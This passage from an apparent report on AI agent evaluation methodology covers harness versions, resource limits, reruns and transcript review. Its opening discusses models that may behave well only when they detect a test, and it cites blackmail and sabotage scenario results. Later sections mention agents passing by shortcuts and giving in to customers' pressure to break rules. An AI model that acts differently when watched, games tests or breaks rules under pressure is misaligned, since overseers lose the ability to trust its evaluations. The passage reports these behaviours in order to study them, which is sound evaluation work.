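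Both readings can be partly right, because they differ mainly on how far a finding generalises. As with tests of ability, one confirmed act of deception is stronger evidence than a clean record, but it doesn't show how often agents deceive in other harnesses.

Some kinds of evidence do help to separate the readings. One is a placebo. In another Prism experiment, removing a sentence that praised independent work lowered the test's own blackmail score from 72.5% to 57.5%. Replacing it with a neutral sentence lowered the score to 55.0%, so there is no reason to credit the sentence's meaning. (With 40 runs of each version, the whole change could be chance.)

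Harmless matching tasks also help, because they show whether an agent that did no harm was able to do anything. So does running several models in several harnesses. If the models rank in the same order across harnesses, as they mostly did in *SABER*, the differences between them probably reflect lasting tendencies.

The most informative experiment would make a scenario gradually more realistic while keeping the task and the tools the same. If misconduct disappeared as the scenario became more believable, the model had probably been playing along with an obvious fiction, whereas if it increased, the model had probably been behaving well because it thought it was being tested. AISI has built much of what this experiment would need, but the four models it tested committed no sabotage, so there was no rate to compare.

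*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formally sets out a limit to what behaviour alone can show. A model that always follows the rules and one that follows them only when it detects a test will produce the same test transcripts with the same probabilities if both can recognise every test, so no number of tests will tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro recommends examining the model's internal workings as well. That isn't conclusive either, because in some of his experiments, training removed the bad behaviour while the model's internal signals still differed between test and non-test situations.

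The less a model can tell tests from real use, the smaller this problem becomes. Let *A* be the accuracy of the best possible judge at picking out the test from a pair of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. For any behaviour visible in the transcripts,

difference between its rates in tests and in real use ≤ 2A − 1

If the judge can only guess, *A* is 0.5 and the rates must be equal. AISI measured 62% on everyday coding tasks, so the rates there could differ by up to 24 points, or by more if a better judge than the models exists. Models recognise the sabotage scenarios much more easily, so the formula rules out very little for those.

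## What it takes to reproduce and compare agent results

People who repeat an agent evaluation may want to reproduce the run, the score or the conclusion. An engineer tracking down a bug wants the same run, command for command. A reader who doubts a leaderboard wants to know whether a rerun gives the same score, within the usual variation between reruns. A buyer or researcher usually wants to know whether a conclusion, such as that one model is better than another, holds on other machines and in other harnesses.

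Evaluators can rarely repeat a run exactly when the agent calls a model over the internet, and Bjarnason and colleagues saw runs diverge even at temperature 0. But if evaluators save the files an agent leaves behind, anyone can repeat the grading, which is enough to settle a dispute about whether the grading was wrong.

Getting the same score is a fairly loose target because scores vary between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same configuration will differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20, so a repeat that scores 3 points below the published result doesn't contradict it.

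Defects in a benchmark can change agents' scores without much changing their ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the agents stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.958). Even a correlation that high leaves room for a typical agent to move one or two places, so the audit gives less support to claims about which agent is fourth and which is fifth.

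### Memory and processor limits

Two evaluations can use the same model, harness and benchmark and still run on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes how the company ran into this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model.

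A container has two memory settings, the amount the system reserves for it and the amount at which the system kills it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends memory and processor resources for each task, and Anthropic had used the recommended memory figure for both settings. A brief spike in memory use could therefore end an attempt that was going well. The official leaderboard ran on a service that let containers temporarily exceed the recommended figure.

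Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no cap. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors (%) | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8 | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1 | Slightly higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
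| No cap | 0.5 | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. The score barely rose because most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources made the tasks easier. Between the threefold setting and no cap, errors fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that gain, so most of it came from attempts that hadn't crashed.

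For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, and some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need very little memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, much as a harness can. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

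The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each at different memory limits, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Assuming the 13% flip rate that Liu and Han measured on hard tasks, this difference is about two standard errors, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a lower and an upper limit for each task, set so that scores at the two agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests killing a container at three times the recommended amount. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the two configurations are documented and match. The advice is sensible, but a p-value of 0.40 for the difference between strict enforcement and the threefold limit doesn't show that they are equivalent. The score rose by nearly 2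 points, and a larger experiment might find that the rise was real. A better test would bound the difference, as Liu and Han did for harnesses.

Anthropic's staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy. The staff haven't measured this effect, but it is a reason to spread runs over several days.

### One name, many releases

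An agent harness may change several times a week while keeping the same name. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted releases of five open-source harnesses over roughly a year. OpenCode averaged 18 a week, Codex 12 and Qwen Code 10, compared with fewer than one a week for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Most such harnesses update themselves or prompt users to upgrade, so a week-long evaluation could start on one release and finish on another without anyone deciding to change the harness.

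To measure the effect, they ran one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. They hosted the model on their own server so that nobody could update it. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for 3,500 attempts in total.

The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend over time (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). The best release, one of the earliest, solved 39% of tasks, and the worst solved 23%. Token use rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The later releases had longer instructions and took more turns, and these two effects compound because the harness resends the history at every turn.

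Much of the variation in pass rate from one release to the next in Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study may be noise, although some releases probably did differ. The two runs of each release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which gives each release's average a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Chance alone would then spread 35 equally good releases over about 10 points, compared with the observed spread of 16. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the variation can't be chance because the two runs of each release agreed closely, but their test shows only that the second set of runs wasn't systematically better or worse than the first.

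The absence of a trend also doesn't rule out a moderate improvement, because with 35 releases the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, which could have hurt the later releases more because they took more turns.

The changes in token use are much clearer. One release came out a day after its predecessor and solved the same 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents command output to the model. The automated tests all passed because they checked whether the software worked, not how the agent behaved. Users who notice that an agent has become slower or more expensive usually blame the model.

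Liu and Han found a similar result over a longer gap when they tested a year-old release of Claude Code. It solved only one or two fewer of the 45 hard tasks than the current release, at less than half the cost. Comparing it with each of three current runs gave 12 flips in 135 comparisons, while comparing the current runs with one another gave 6. With only 45 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of several points.

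Both experiments suggest that failing to record an agent's version undermines claims about cost more than claims about accuracy. An occasional broken release is an exception. Ben Sghaier and colleagues excluded one version of Qwen Code because a bug had removed most of the agent's tools, so its score would have been very misleading.

Models can change under a fixed name too. After Liu and Han's first round, DeepSeek retired DeepSeek-V4-Flash and began serving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under the same API name. The old model had solved 19 of the hard tasks in OpenCode and 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Anyone repeating the experiment with the same settings would now get 27 in OpenCode and 20 or 21 in mini-SWE-agent, and would conclude that OpenCode, rather than mini-SWE-agent, was the better harness.

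Zhu and colleagues point out that programs for serving open models differ in their implementation, so the same weights can give different output on different servers. Content filters also vary. A prompt that works through OpenAI's own service may fail on Microsoft's Azure, and this would be counted as the agent's failure.

Agent benchmarks can also depend on outside resources that change. BrowseComp's questions depend on the live web, and when researchers saved copies of the relevant pages for a later version, they found that a substantial share of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, some of the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 arose because software that the tasks relied on had changed after the benchmark's release.

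### Harness cards and environment manifests

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a harness card, a structured description of the harness in seven layers. The table shows some of the information required for each layer, along with the entries for the most elaborate harness in their experiment.

| Layer | What the evaluator discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Type of container, network access, limits on time and steps | Docker; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
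| Tools | List of tools, how the harness describes them, form of error messages | Only tools relevant to the task; structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, what the harness condenses or retrieves | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps |
| Scheduling | Rules for stopping, retrying and undoing work | Three retries; can go back three checkpoints |
| Observability | What the harness records | Full logs; last ten checkpoints |
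| Verification | Checks on replies and finished work | Check after each step; detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a human must approve | List of permitted tools |

A card lets readers see at once that two scores come from runs with different step limits, or that only one harness checked the agent's work. Two GPT-5 scores on SWE-bench Pro, both labeled SWE-agent, differ by 13 points, and a card would have shown that they were obtained with different turn limits.

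But the card doesn't require researchers to report the harness's release number, the memory and processor limits, the maximum length of each reply or the date. A limit on reply length probably caused OpenCode to fail many tasks in Liu and Han's experiment, yet Zhang and colleagues report theirs, 4,096 tokens, elsewhere in their paper. A written description also can't capture every detail of a program, so two engineers who each built a harness from the same card would write different prompts. For a closed product such as Claude Code, an outsider can fill in only part of the card.

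An environment manifest can cover most of what the card omits. This is a file, preferably one that software can read, that lists everything about the machine and the run that could affect the result:

- the exact container image, with the versions of the installed software
- the memory and processor limits, both reserved and maximum
- the release of the harness and any programs it downloads
- the exact version of the model, the service that ran it, its settings and the cap on each reply
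- the username, the working folder, the operating system and any instruction files
- the date in the prompt and on the container's clock
- the rules for network access, and how much of the project's history the agent could see
- the start and end times of the run

The OpenCode harness downloads its search program the first time it needs it. On a machine without internet access, the download fails and two of OpenCode's tools stop working. Liu and Han ran OpenCode with and without the program, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its score on the hard tasks was 11 percentage points lower without it. That is a difference of only five tasks, so some of the gap may be luck. A reader who knew only OpenCode's release number could not tell the two setups apart.

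A manifest can include only what the evaluator can observe. For example, the evaluator can record the name used to call a provider's model on 3 December, but can't tell whether the provider changed its servers that afternoon or added its own instructions to the prompt.

### What the other remedies can and cannot fix

Recording a setting makes a difference visible, but controlling it removes the difference. Most of the available controls also have side effects.

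| Remedy | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date in the prompt | Stops the prompt from changing every day | Providers may add their own date; the container's clock has to agree |
| A fixed harness release, with updates off | Stops silent changes during a test | Users may have moved on to a newer release within days |
| A fixed model version | Makes later runs comparable | A vendor can withdraw a hosted model |
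| Neutral usernames and folders | Remove hints such as "azure" or "poc" | Any wording can still flip a few results |
| A sealed network and a cleaned project history | Stop agents from looking up the answer | The model may remember the answer; some tools may stop working |
| Reruns | Show how much results vary by chance | A fault that affects every run equally stays hidden |
| One locked harness | Removes harness differences from a comparison of models | The ranking may not hold in another harness |
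| A factorial design | Separates the effects of model, harness and their interaction | It covers only the harnesses tested, and the number of runs multiplies |

Reruns can make a faulty result look reliable. If a memory limit kills the same five tasks every time, ten runs will agree closely on a score that is too low. Testing in a single harness also limits how reliable a result can be, and reruns don't raise that limit.

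Fixing every setting is best for reproducing a score, but it can mislead evaluators about whether a conclusion holds under other settings. If every laboratory tested its agents with the same date, folder name and memory limit, their scores would be comparable, but they would all reflect any peculiarities of that setup. To test a conclusion more widely, an evaluator has to vary some of these details on purpose, for example by using five dates and five neutral folder names across the runs.

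### What a score conceals

None of these controls shows how an agent got its result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators have to read the transcripts, because an agent may pass by taking a shortcut or fail because a test is broken. Scores also omit how severe a failure was, so a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error can get the same zero as one that deleted a whole branch of the project.

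Their main example is the airline version of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They examined transcripts from 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy the agent had received. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, the models had solved 20.8% of all the tasks in all five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the 25 sound tasks.

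The doubling implies that the models passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks all five times, so those tasks were mostly adding zeros to the average. Kirgis and colleagues developed their criteria from tasks that nearly every agent failed, and then looked for correct work that the grader had rejected. They didn't look as hard for wrong work that it had accepted, so the true figure could be somewhat lower than 40.0%.

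On 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the rules. The transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. For an airline, that difference may matter more than a few points on the benchmark.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts by hand, so evaluators use a model to search them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading example transcripts to turn it into explicit criteria, and then checking the model's labels against human judgements on transcripts that weren't used to write the criteria. For a rare and serious event, such as a deleted database, the search should accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, because a person can check false alarms quickly. False alarms and missed cases matter equally when the goal is to estimate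 how often something happens. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, to check whether the evaluation had worked as intended.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that benchmark designers can foresee every shortcut, though they accept some critics' point that a well-built benchmark would, in theory, make reading transcripts unnecessary. The audits of SWE-bench support their doubt, since the maintainers believed they had removed the later project history and then learned from transcripts that they hadn't. A model reading transcripts can make mistakes too, but looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task.

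Transcripts can't reliably show that a model remembered a fix, and they may not contain everything the model received. Liu and Han's transcripts from Claude Code and OpenCode lack the system prompts and tool descriptions, so the researchers had to estimate the length of that missing text from the size of the first request. They also found that the software used to convert Claude Code's records had added information the model never received, which roughly doubled the apparent size of each tool result. To know exactly what the model received, an evaluator has to save the requests sent to it.

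### Testing a claimed 5-point gain

Suppose a developer announces that version 2 of a harness scores 5 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than version 1 with the same model. The evidence is one run of each version on 45 hard tasks.

That evidence is almost worthless. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of about 13 points only half the time. Their method gives about a 6% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Even a statistically significant result would be misleading, because the measured gain would have to be at least 13 points, more than twice the true 5.

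The first fix is to use more tasks. At the flip rate Liu and Han observed, an evaluation with fewer than 55 tasks can't meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a difference, however large the difference is. With the 445 tasks they could score in their large set, a 5-point difference reaches significance about 80% of the time.

The second repair is to run each version twice. This shows how often tasks flip when nothing has changed, and it makes the average more precise. If two runs disagree on a share *f* of *n* tasks, and each version has *k* runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about

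√(f / (n × k))

With *f* at 14%, *n* at 445 and *k* at 2, the standard error is 1.25 points. A true gain of 5 points is four times that, so it would almost certainly be detected.

Before starting, the evaluator writes down the main comparison, the test and how attempts that hit a limit will be treated. In Arjmandi's experiment, the rule for timeouts alone moved a score by about 7 points, so nobody should choose it after seeing the results. Liu and Han first set out to show that harnesses differed by less than 10 points, then lowered the threshold to 5 after the large set had run. This made their claim harder to support, but a late change in another study could make a claim easier to support.

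Both versions then run in identical containers with the same memory limits, date and folder name. Internet access and automatic updates are turned off. Their attempts go into one mixed queue so that a slowdown on the model's servers affects both equally.

Suppose version 1 solves 320 tasks in one run and 316 in another, and version 2 solves 339 and 343. The averages are 318 and 341, a gap of 23 tasks or 5.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 7.6. So far, the results support the claim that version 2 solves more tasks.

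Next, the evaluator reads the transcripts of tasks that version 2 solved more often. If version 2 had found the answers in the project's history, the gain would not count as an improvement. Suppose instead that many of version 1's failures ended when it hit its reply length limit, which version 2 had raised. The evaluator raises the limit in version 1 and runs it twice more, and the gap falls to 2 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 4.5. Version 2 is still better as shipped, and a user who can't change the limit should prefer it. But if the developer had credited the gain to a new planning feature, little evidence for that claim remains.

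The result so far applies to one model, so the evaluator repeats the original comparison with a second model to see whether the gain carries over. This gives the two-by-two grid that Zhang and colleagues regard as the smallest valid factorial design. The difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the evaluator would detect a 5-point difference about four times in five. If the second model gains only 1 point, the developer should name the first model in the claim.

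The final report would give the difference and its interval, the number of tasks and runs, the flip rate between reruns, the model, the harness card, the manifest and a link to the transcripts. The two-version comparison takes 1,780 attempts and the full grid takes 3,560, plus 890 for the rerun with the higher cap.

### Cost, secrecy and slower improvement

A company that sells a coding agent can afford a comparison of this size, though cost is the most obvious objection to running one. Zhang and colleagues' grid of three models and three harnesses took 1,800 attempts, about as many as the two-version comparison above, and cost $215.79, or roughly 12 cents per attempt.

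But harder tasks can cost far more. In the results published with Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, about 80 times as many as Zhang and colleagues' entire grid. A university group can't repeat that several times for every model, though it can still publish a card and a manifest, which cost almost nothing, and describe a small lead as unresolved. Having a model read existing transcripts also costs less than producing new ones, because the judging model reads each transcript a few times, while an agent resends its history at every step.

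Companies may object that transcripts and cards would expose trade secrets, customers' data or the answers to the test. The last concern is serious, since published solutions can end up in the training data of later models. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing private details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. This helps, but readers have to trust the few people with access. Companies could also disclose only part of the material. Liu and Han plan to release full transcripts for the two open-source harnesses, but only the sequence of tool calls and their results for Claude Code. A vendor could state its time limits, retry rules and release number without publishing its prompts.

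Developers may also fear that careful testing will slow them down. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide to agent evaluations that testing can look like overhead, but argues that teams without tests eventually hear from users that the agent feels worse and can only guess whether they are right. Ben Sghaier and colleagues' results support this, since every automated test passed despite the 52% jump in token use.

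Still, a team that releases 18 versions of a harness a week can't evaluate each one thoroughly. Running 445 tasks once per release would take about 8,000 attempts a week and would miss most accuracy changes smaller than 5 points. A more practical routine is to check token use and tool calls on a few dozen tasks for every release, because large changes in either are visible in small samples, and to measure accuracy properly once a month or before a major release.

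Zhang and colleagues themselves worry that requiring everyone to use one harness would discourage better designs. Disclosure avoids this problem because developers can change whatever they like as long as they report it. Zhu and colleagues would also leave commercial products alone and standardize only the tests that compare models.

### What leaderboards ask for

Leaderboards have begun to adopt some of these practices, with Terminal-Bench among the furthest along. For version 4.0, its maintainers set memory, processor and time limits by Anthropic's method: they first ran the tasks with generous limits, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Some attempts still fail because a reply is too long, as happened with Sonnet 5, for which the maintainers hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer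 replies.

Users can now tell from the version number what to do with old results. A change in the first digit means the tasks, prompts or resources have changed, so agents have to run again. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0, for example, are not comparable. A change in the second digit means only the grader has changed, so the maintainers can regrade saved work. If only the third digit changes, old scores remain valid.

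The leaderboard for version 2.1 lists the model, the harness, the date and a margin of error for each entry. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2, each with a margin of 2.3 points. The difference of 3.3 points is about as large as the two margins combined (√(2.3² + 2.3²) = 3.3). The leaderboard doesn't list the harness's release number. The date narrows it down to a few releases for Codex, which had about 12 a week when Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted them.

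Entrants may not change time limits or resources, according to *Terminal-Bench 2*, a page on the third-party tracking site Codesota. This rule would be useful, but the page isn't a reliable source for the details because it also lists the benchmark as having 152 tasks instead of 89.

AISI, a government body, warns that a restricted token budget can make comparisons between models unequal and lead officials to underestimate what agents can do. This advice to evaluators is not binding.

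It is harder to make a benchmark independent of AI developers than to disclose how it is run. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI help pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs, and the researcher who wrote Anthropic's resource study did the calibration for version 4.0. The maintainers publish their data and discuss fixes in public, so outsiders can check the work.

Version 4.0 also has only 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. At a 13% flip rate, comparing two agents with one run each would reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. With five attempts at each task, that threshold falls to between 5 and 6 points, so even this carefully documented leaderboard can't reliably detect a 3-point lead.
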